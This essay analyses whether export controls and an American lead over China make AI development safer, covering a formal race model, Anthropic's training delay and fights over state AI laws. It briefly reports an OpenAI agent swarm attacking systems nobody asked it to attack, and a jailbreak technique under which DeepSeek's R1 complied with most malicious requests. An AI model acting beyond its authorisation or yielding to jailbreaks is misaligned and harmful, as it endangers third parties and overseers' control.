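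Jin and colleagues find that researchers at American companies also mention Chinese models in their papers, but that the models hardly ever appear in American patents. They suspect that lawyers keep the names out of patents, which would hide some commercial use. The names could equally be missing because companies build their products on American models.

People would have used cheap, capable models that anyone can download even without export controls. Meta published the weights of its Llama models when it could buy all the chips it wanted, because giving a product away is a common way to challenge a market leader. The largest Chinese models also need a lot of hardware to run. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more AI chips to serve it. Outside China, many of the chips running these models will be Nvidia's.

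## Does a larger American lead make AI development safer?

Some advocates defend the limits on safety grounds. They argue that in a close race, developers skip tests and governments put off rules, while a country well ahead of its rival can slow down without falling behind. If they are right, holding back Chinese AI could also reduce the danger from American AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly because it could then "cash in" some of its lead for extra work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him and disagree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think he assumed too easily both that China would let the US get so far ahead and that an American government would use the lead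 for safety.

### Anthropic's version of the argument

Anthropic gave a fuller version in its 2028 paper:

1. If Chinese developers are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models sooner and with less testing.
2. Governments hesitate to require more care, for fear of falling behind.
3. Chinese developers take fewer precautions than American ones. They also often publish their weights, so anyone can remove the safeguards.
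4. With a lead of 12 to 24 months, the US and its allies would have "breathing room" to set rules before China had comparable models.
5. A large lead would also give Washington more leverage in talks with Beijing about AI safety.

Anthropic's evidence is mostly about the third step. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published any on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer dangerous requests of this kind than American models did.

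A company can test a model without publishing the results, so the first figure may understate how much testing companies do. The comparison of refusals is stronger evidence, and it came from a government body rather than from Anthropic, which competes with these developers. The comparison is a good reason to prefer that American companies reach dangerous capabilities first. But it doesn't show that a close race makes anyone careless, because DeepSeek's weak safeguards could equally reflect a small safety staff or different priorities. A better test would compare how long American companies spent on safety testing when the gap was narrow and when it was wide. The gap has varied enough since 2023 to allow this comparison.

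The second step has more support, since President Trump has used the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules. It is less clear that a wider lead would change his mind. In September 2026 he said the US was already leading China "and all others", and he still opposed strict regulation.

The lead that Anthropic wants would also be hard to get from chips alone. If the frontier advances by a factor of 8 to 14 a year in effective compute, as the earlier calculation assumed, lengthening a seven-month lead to 12 months would require multiplying the American advantage in compute by 2.4 to 3. A 24-month lead would require multiplying it by 19 to 42. Tighter limits might achieve the 12-month lead, especially if American companies also stopped distillation, but 24 months looks out of reach.

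### A model of a race between teams

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, three researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, worked out when a lead would buy safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first transformative AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
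- The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster that harms every team equally.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, runs from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so A leads by 0.2. Enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, B can win by choosing just under 0.6, for a payoff of about 0.6. Letting A win would give B only 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5), so B cuts its precautions. If A chooses 0.4, B has to go just below 0.2 to win, for a payoff of about 0.2, the same as it gets from letting A win (0.4 × 0.5). The highest safety level A can choose without tempting B to undercut it is 0.4, which leaves a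 60 per cent risk of disaster.

With a lead of Δ, B gains by undercutting A whenever s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e). The highest level A can keep is therefore:

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

| A's lead | Enmity | A's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

The second row supports Anthropic's argument, since doubling the lead cuts the risk from 60 per cent to 20. But halving the enmity cuts it by the same amount. If a policy doubles both the lead and the enmity, as in the last row, the risk does not change. Whether export controls make the race safer therefore depends on how much enmity they add for each month of lead they gain.

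The paper's most surprising result is that the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. Suppose there are two teams, capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, it chooses a safety level of c ÷ (1 + e), where c is its capability and e is the enmity, and the average risk is 56 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the average risk is 42 per cent. With a maximum capability of 2 and total enmity, private knowledge is safer than public knowledge, with an average risk of 33 per cent against 42, but ignorance is still the safest.

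A team that doesn't know where it stands relative to its rivals can't tell whether cutting precautions would change the outcome, but a team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in precautions would put it in front. AI developers are closer to the second case because they publish test scores for most of their models, though they keep some of their strongest models private.

### The nearest rival is American

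In the model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because it brings the leader's nearest rival closer. This is a problem for the argument that holding China back makes AI development safer. Suppose A and B are American companies with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.75, and a Chinese company has 0.4. If enmity between the companies is 0.5, A chooses a safety level of only 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1. A would choose the same level even if export controls reduced the Chinese company's capability to zero.

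American companies may mind losing to each other less than losing to China. If the enmity between American companies A and B were 0.1, A could maintain a safety level of 0.5, still below the 0.8 it could maintain if the Chinese company were its only rival. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, limits on China would do little for safety until something also restrained competition among the American companies.

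The model leaves out a good deal that could support either side. In the model, the race happens once and the loser drops out, but a real Chinese developer that finishes second can still release a dangerous AI system a year later. Including that risk would strengthen the case for the limits, because a delay gives everyone else time to prepare. The model also has no governments that could set a minimum level of safety, no agreements between teams and no wars. It assumes that the leader knows how dangerous its AI is, but a company that underestimates the danger would use a larger lead for something other than safety.

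### Could holding China back make the race worse?

Rendall and colleagues accept that a race would weaken safety, but they reject racing as the remedy. They warn that the US could lose the race, that the competition could lead to war, and that people could lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than they are.

A larger lead makes the first danger less likely and may make the second worse. States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes gone to war to prevent it. If Beijing believed that American superintelligence could neutralise its nuclear weapons, being a year or two behind would give it a reason to act early. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt this. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither country would lightly attack a nuclear power's data centres. Rendall and colleagues worry more about a crisis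 over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

They draw on *A Costly Illusion of Control* for several of these points. It is a 2025 Cairo Review essay by Paul Triolo, the consultant who later commented on the remote-access rule. They cite him for the warning that the US might not win an AI race, and for the effect of such a race on tensions over Taiwan. They also take from him the idea of bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as a first step towards cooperation.

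Holding China back could also draw it into a race it has not yet joined. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were in such a race. They note that much of the American lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

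The claim reasonably describes what the Chinese government has said, but it may be going out of date. In September 2026, 33 researchers from ByteDance, two leading universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a five-stage plan for AI that improves its own successors. The plan is a research agenda and doesn't commit the government to anything.

The safety argument also doesn't depend on Beijing aiming for superintelligence, because Chinese companies put pressure on American developers by releasing low-priced models close to the frontier every few weeks. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is more relevant to the role of enmity. If American officials and companies have persuaded themselves that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster, they will accept more risk to prevent it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want the US to stay competitive,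 warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

Chinese responses to Anthropic suggest that the argument does some harm to cooperation. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development and talks with China, but also for keeping the export controls. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), published on the conservative commentary site HotAir. A review from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the company's safety message as part of a long-term strategy that also includes defence work and lobbying. Chinese officials would probably have disliked the controls however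 Amodei defended them, but they can easily dismiss the safety proposals as a cover for the controls when the same company asks for both.

Still, governments can cooperate on safety while they restrict trade. During the Cold War, the US told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, even though CoCom was restricting Western sales there. Rendall and colleagues use the same example to argue that the US should share solutions to alignment, since no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. Sharing them would help with the danger they fear most and would not require the US to lift any chip controls.

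### Anthropic's six-week delay

The argument assumes that companies with a lead will use some of it to improve safety. Anthropic offered a test of this on 30 November 2026, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

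Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial for companies in such a close race. It is 12 per cent of a 12-month lead over China and 23 per cent of a six-month one. It would be nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, so caution puts more of Anthropic's lead at risk in the domestic race than in the race with China.

In the same essay Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He argues that tighter export controls would preserve the American lead and so let companies work more carefully, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He wants the US to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, and to cut off remote access from China to data centres. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*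 that Amodei supports the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills.

The lead over China probably did not cause the delay, and fear of an accident seems to have mattered more. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Neither reason depends on the size of the lead. In May, his company had said that a lead of 12 to 24 months would provide breathing room, yet it slowed down with a shorter one.

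Outsiders can't confirm how much Anthropic gave up. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that the company's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one. On 26 October, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic moved something. A commenter under StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time refining those models anyway. Another commenter points out that Anthropic has also moved researchers to safety work, which is a sacrifice. InfoCom puts the number of researchers moved at dozens so far, with more than 100 to follow.

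The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, although index funds also had to buy them because MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes.

### How much time does the delay buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate how much later dangerous AI would arrive because of the six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

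Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to analyze both waiting periods, so its figures are not independent of Lifland's.

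| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The first two columns are Lifland's medians, and his figures in the second row are for waits of 60 to 90 days. The last column comes from Gould and Bostock. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. None of these measures would provide that much time. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks developers should stop altogether, says the 14-day offer leaves him nearly speechless (Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

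Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's "two to three days" can both be right, because the first describes what one company could lose in a race by giving up six weeks and the second describes how much time the world gains. The difference is a reason for caution about the whole argument, since a company can give up a noticeable part of its lead and make AI very little safer. However, if the company uses the delay to improve security and that stops someone from stealing the weights, the improvement could matter more than the extra time.

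Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks a year or two could be enough, so an American lead is central to his plan. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead. He therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and a serious attempt at a deal with China. If China refused and raced ahead, his fallback would be to use the lead to go as slowly as the US could without losing, and to try to slow China down as well.

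A lead may also last longer than either of them assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers draw on American work so heavily that they would slow down if American developers did. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to copy in that time, so the gap might hardly change. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models. On this reasoning, that pause should reduce Anthropic's lead over China less than a training pause of the same length would.

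The estimate rests on limited evidence about distillation, and the situation is changing. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow. But Chinese developers would then depend less on American progress, so each month of American delay would shorten the lead by closer to a full month.

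### The US-China talks of 2026

Finally, Anthropic claims that a lead gives the US leverage. The US and China discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026, while American models were still some months ahead.

In September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed both steps in a note to his November essay. The two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

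Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

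These meetings are evidence against the strongest claim on each side. The export controls did not stop China from talking, even though BIS released its remote-access rule the same month as the Shenzhen meeting. There is also no sign that China conceded anything because of the American lead. An incident hotline is useful to both countries whatever the gap between them, and China had its own reasons to endorse human control.

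The two governments announced no limits on what developers may train and no right to inspect data centres. The Fudan review says a real slowdown would need developers in several countries to act under the same conditions, with effective verification. Until the talks produce such an arrangement, an American company that slows down has to rely on its lead, because it can't check whether its Chinese competitors are slowing down too.

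## How has competition with China been used against rules for US developers?

Opponents of AI regulation apply the same reasoning to laws for American developers. Testing a model, documenting it and waiting for an auditor take staff, compute and time. An American legislature can require this of OpenAI or Anthropic but hardly of a laboratory in Hangzhou, and the opponents expect the Chinese government to leave its own developers free of such requirements. Since the US has given up billions of dollars in chip sales to stay some months ahead of China, they think it would be odd to lose that lead through its own laws.

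Someone can hold this view and still take the risks of AI seriously. The argument holds only if the rules slow developers noticeably, Chinese developers face no comparable burden, and the delay would harm security more than the rules would help it. People who make the argument usually want something else as well, such as lower costs, less liability, or one national rule instead of fifty state rules.

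### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to publish safety protocols, take "reasonable care" to avoid enabling catastrophes such as biological attacks, and include a way to shut their models down, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). It would also have required them to hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

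Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, set up a campaign website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". In a letter to Wiener that August, the firm wrote that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up and that this was "the worst time" to add burdens (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). But none of the seven objections listed at the start of the letter concerns China. They are about costs for start-ups, criminal and civil liability, vague wording, the shutdown requirement, open-source models and California's economy.

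One of the firm's better points was that fixed thresholds become outdated. The compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so a limit set for the largest companies would soon apply to start-ups. The firm compared these thresholds to American export controls of the 1990s, which classified machines less powerful than a modern smartphone as supercomputers.

The firm also warned that developers would leave California for other states and countries, including China. A company that moves from San Francisco to Austin is still American, so most such moves would take jobs from California without reducing the US lead. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company serving Californians. Andreessen Horowitz interpreted the bill differently and said developers could avoid it by moving.

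In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) made a narrower argument about who should regulate. It said it supported federal regulation and argued that clear federal rules would help the US keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China". It also argued that federal agencies know more about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons than a state board would, and that the bill might drive engineers out of California.

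Wiener replied that he would also prefer Congress to act but doubted it would. On national security, he pointed to two supporters of the bill, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the former assistant defence secretary Andrew Weber, according to Payment Expert (2024). Their support showed that people who had worked on military threats could weigh competition with China and still favour the rules, though it did not settle whether the bill would slow developers.

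Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his published reasons do not mention China. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of their use, and so might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models proved just as dangerous. He worried about curtailing innovation, but he rejected the view that states have no role in addressing AI's implications for national security. The China argument may still have added to the political pressure on him, which included a veto request from eight members of Congress.

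### OpenAI and Google ask for preemption

Six months later OpenAI asked the White House for preemption, meaning federal law would displace state laws. In the March 2025 submission that also set out the company's proposals on chip exports, Lehane listed the "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states" among China's strategic advantages. He reasoned that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the laws would burden only the American companies.

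This argument has some merit, because a state can't easily fine a Chinese developer that has no office or paying customers there, and its residents can download the developer's weights anyway. But Lehane's proposed remedy went well beyond that problem. Companies that joined a "purely voluntary" federal partnership would be protected from liability and from state laws on the security of frontier models. He cited SB 1047 as an example of such a law. In August 2024, OpenAI had argued that the federal government, rather than California, should regulate frontier models. By March 2025, it was proposing that neither should impose binding safety rules on participating companies, which would reduce those companies' costs and legal risk whatever China did.

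Lehane also cited 781 AI bills pending in the states. Such counts exaggerate the burden on frontier developers, because most bills fail and many deal with other subjects, such as deepfakes or hiring. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that favours preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Google asked the White House to preempt a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, according to TechTarget.

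### The Senate rejects a moratorium, 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote a Senate version that tied the ban to $500 million in broadband grants. He and his allies in the technology industry argued that the ban would keep the US ahead of China in AI, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The ban was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports.

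Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, feared that the ban would undermine state laws protecting children and consumers. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. By then 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states had opposed it, according to Inside Privacy.

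The vote overstates how many senators disagreed with Cruz, because he joined the majority himself after the compromise failed. PBS reported that he afterwards blamed opponents including China, Newsom and a teachers' union leader.

The main opponents did not dispute the importance of staying ahead. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, said it would let Congress work on a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" in AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She objected that the ban would override state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. The China argument gives little reason to block such laws, since a rule against deepfakes doesn't slow the training of frontier models.

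### The AI Action Plan and the December order

Three weeks after the vote, the White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens with a statement by Trump that "global competitors" are racing to exploit AI and that the US must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. Its recommendations begin with removing red tape. The plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", MeriTalk reports, and recommends keeping federal AI money from states with burdensome rules. It also promises not to interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation, according to Construction Dive, but does not specify which laws would qualify.

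On 11 December 2025 Trump went further with Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order does not name China, but in it he wrote that the US was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies could win only if they were free from "cumbersome regulation".

Trump made three specific complaints about state laws:

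- Fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups.
- Some laws make developers build "ideological bias" into their models. His example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.
- Some states regulate beyond their own borders.

All three objections would apply even if China had no AI industry. A strict federal law that replaced the state laws would resolve the first and third as well as a lenient one would, so those two support uniform rules rather than light ones. Only the passage about the race with China supports light rules, and Trump gave no evidence there that any state law had slowed a developer. Three days earlier, he had announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, which was likely to help Chinese developers far more directly than a disclosure law in Colorado would.

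The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose some of their broadband funding. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws but leave in place state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. These exceptions met part of Blackburn's objection.

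An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the pressure may have worked in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's AI discrimination law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The original law dealt with bias in AI decisions rather than the safety of frontier models, so its repeal had little to do with any race to build the best model.

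### The preemption bills of 2026

Only Congress could override the state laws outright. It had already left preemption out of the defence bill for 2026, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a new attempt at preemption. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the framework responded to 50 regulatory regimes that would stifle innovation and "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race".

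Preemption alone would have left frontier developers with very few AI-specific duties. Congress still had no comprehensive AI law to replace the state ones, as the president of the Council on Foreign Relations noted that June (Froman, *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*).

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, but let them regulate how people use the models. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and let independent auditors check them every six months. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*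 (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected.

The two sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. They introduced the one covering frontier developers, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the old control on model weights. It would require them to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. It would also bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits or incident reports.

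*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, Trahan will have to reintroduce it.

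A federal minimum standard would do little for companies that mainly object to differing state rules, since each state could still add its own duties. On 1 December, Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, argued for a single national standard mainly because conflicting rules are costly, especially for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected even to a temporary freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

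### The state laws that passed anyway

While Congress argued, three states passed safety laws for frontier developers.

| Law | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Passed 2025, applies from 2027 |
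| Illinois, SB 315 | Report serious incidents; submit to third-party safety audits | Passed May 2026 |

Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, had left SB 1047's shutdown requirement and duty of reasonable care out of SB 53. In a press release from his office, he said the new bill wrote into law the safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily.

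Wiener's description implies that the law can't slow US companies much against China, because it requires what they already do. It also implies that the law adds little safety as long as they keep their promises. The law matters most if competition tempts one company to stop testing, because it would spare the others from having to choose between doing the same and falling behind. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Wiener proposed SB 53 as a model for a national standard. Such a standard would also address the complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

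The Illinois audit requirement goes further, since a company can't meet it by publishing a document it wrote itself. It was the first of its kind in the country, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (Scott Wiener's office, 2026).

That press release, from September 2026, also contains a proposal that is much more vulnerable to the China argument. Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the sponsors of the three laws, urged the leading AI companies to agree to a slower pace of development, verified by outside experts, until safety research catches up. This would deliberately delay developers, whereas publishing a safety plan takes them little time. The announcement doesn't mention China or explain what the companies should do if Chinese developers don't slow down.

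### Does China regulate its own developers?

China regulates its AI companies, contrary to the premise that it leaves them alone. It issued rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, for synthetic media such as deepfakes in 2022 and for generative AI in 2023. Before a company can offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it has to pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that companies had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The regulator holds a provider responsible for what its model produces, and it can fine or suspend the provider.

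These duties differ in purpose from the American state laws. A Chinese assessment mostly covers what a chatbot might tell the public, including political content the government forbids, discrimination and violations of privacy. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The 2023 Chinese rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a Chinese developer could train a very dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything under those rules. SB 53 covers some of the risks of internal use.

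Chinese developers' weak safety record is consistent with this difference. Hundreds of filings evidently did not lead them to take the kind of precautions that California asks for.

The comparison with China helps opponents of American rules if they mean that Beijing doesn't require frontier safety work, which is largely true. But their argument is about speed, and waiting for a regulator's approval delays a developer whether the regulator is checking for bioweapons risks or political content. By that measure China's system is stricter than California's, since SB 53 lets a company release a model without anyone's permission. Chinese developers have kept releasing models close to the frontier under their system, though they might have moved faster without the approval requirement. The number of filings doesn't show how long each one took.

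Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 as a sign that China isn't rushing to build human-level AI. This evidence is weaker, because a government that expects a long race could sensibly accept slower model development now to build its own chip industry.

### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) is the most systematic attack on the argument, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, sets aside whether the US and China are really in a race and gives three reasons why a country in such a race would not gain security by dropping its safety rules.

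First, Abiri argues that leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a country that gives up safety for speed gains only a brief advantage. Second, good rules need not slow innovation. Abiri cites research on environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness and some increase in clean inventions. Third, deregulation creates its own security threats, with cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then biological weapons within reach of small groups, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control.

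The figure for the narrowing gap compares test scores, which makes it less informative than it appears. Measured in time, the American lead has averaged about seven months since 2023, and a lead of that size can last for years if both sides keep advancing. The environmental comparison is also imperfect, because emission limits bind every carmaker that sells in a market, including foreign ones, and create demand for cleaner cars. A frontier safety law binds mainly the developers in its jurisdiction, and customers may not pay more for a model with a better safety plan.

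A defender of the argument could also use Abiri's first point to support it. If capabilities spread to China within months, American rules can't keep dangerous AI out of the world. They only delay when the US gets it, and a Chinese company publishes the weights of a similar model soon afterwards. And if AI speeds up AI research, as Anthropic expects, even a short lead at the right moment could grow into a lasting one.

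This is the best reply to Abiri, but it doesn't justify dropping every rule. American developers usually reach a new capability first, when defenders are least prepared, so their precautions matter most in the months before anyone else catches up. Rules that make companies protect their model weights would also slow the spread that Abiri describes. An accident inside an American laboratory would harm Americans regardless of what Chinese laboratories were doing.

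The disagreement is over whether a safety rule is worth having when the rival country doesn't adopt one. If each country gains by cutting its rules whatever the other does, only an agreement between them will help, and a country that regulates alone loses. Abiri thinks a country is safer with the rules even if its rival has none. That is probably true of inexpensive measures such as incident reports and security for model weights, but much less certain for a rule that would hold back American models for a year.

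### Do safety rules measurably slow developers?

None of the documents in this debate measures how much a frontier safety law has delayed a model. The most prominent figure on the industry side is CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the speed of frontier research.

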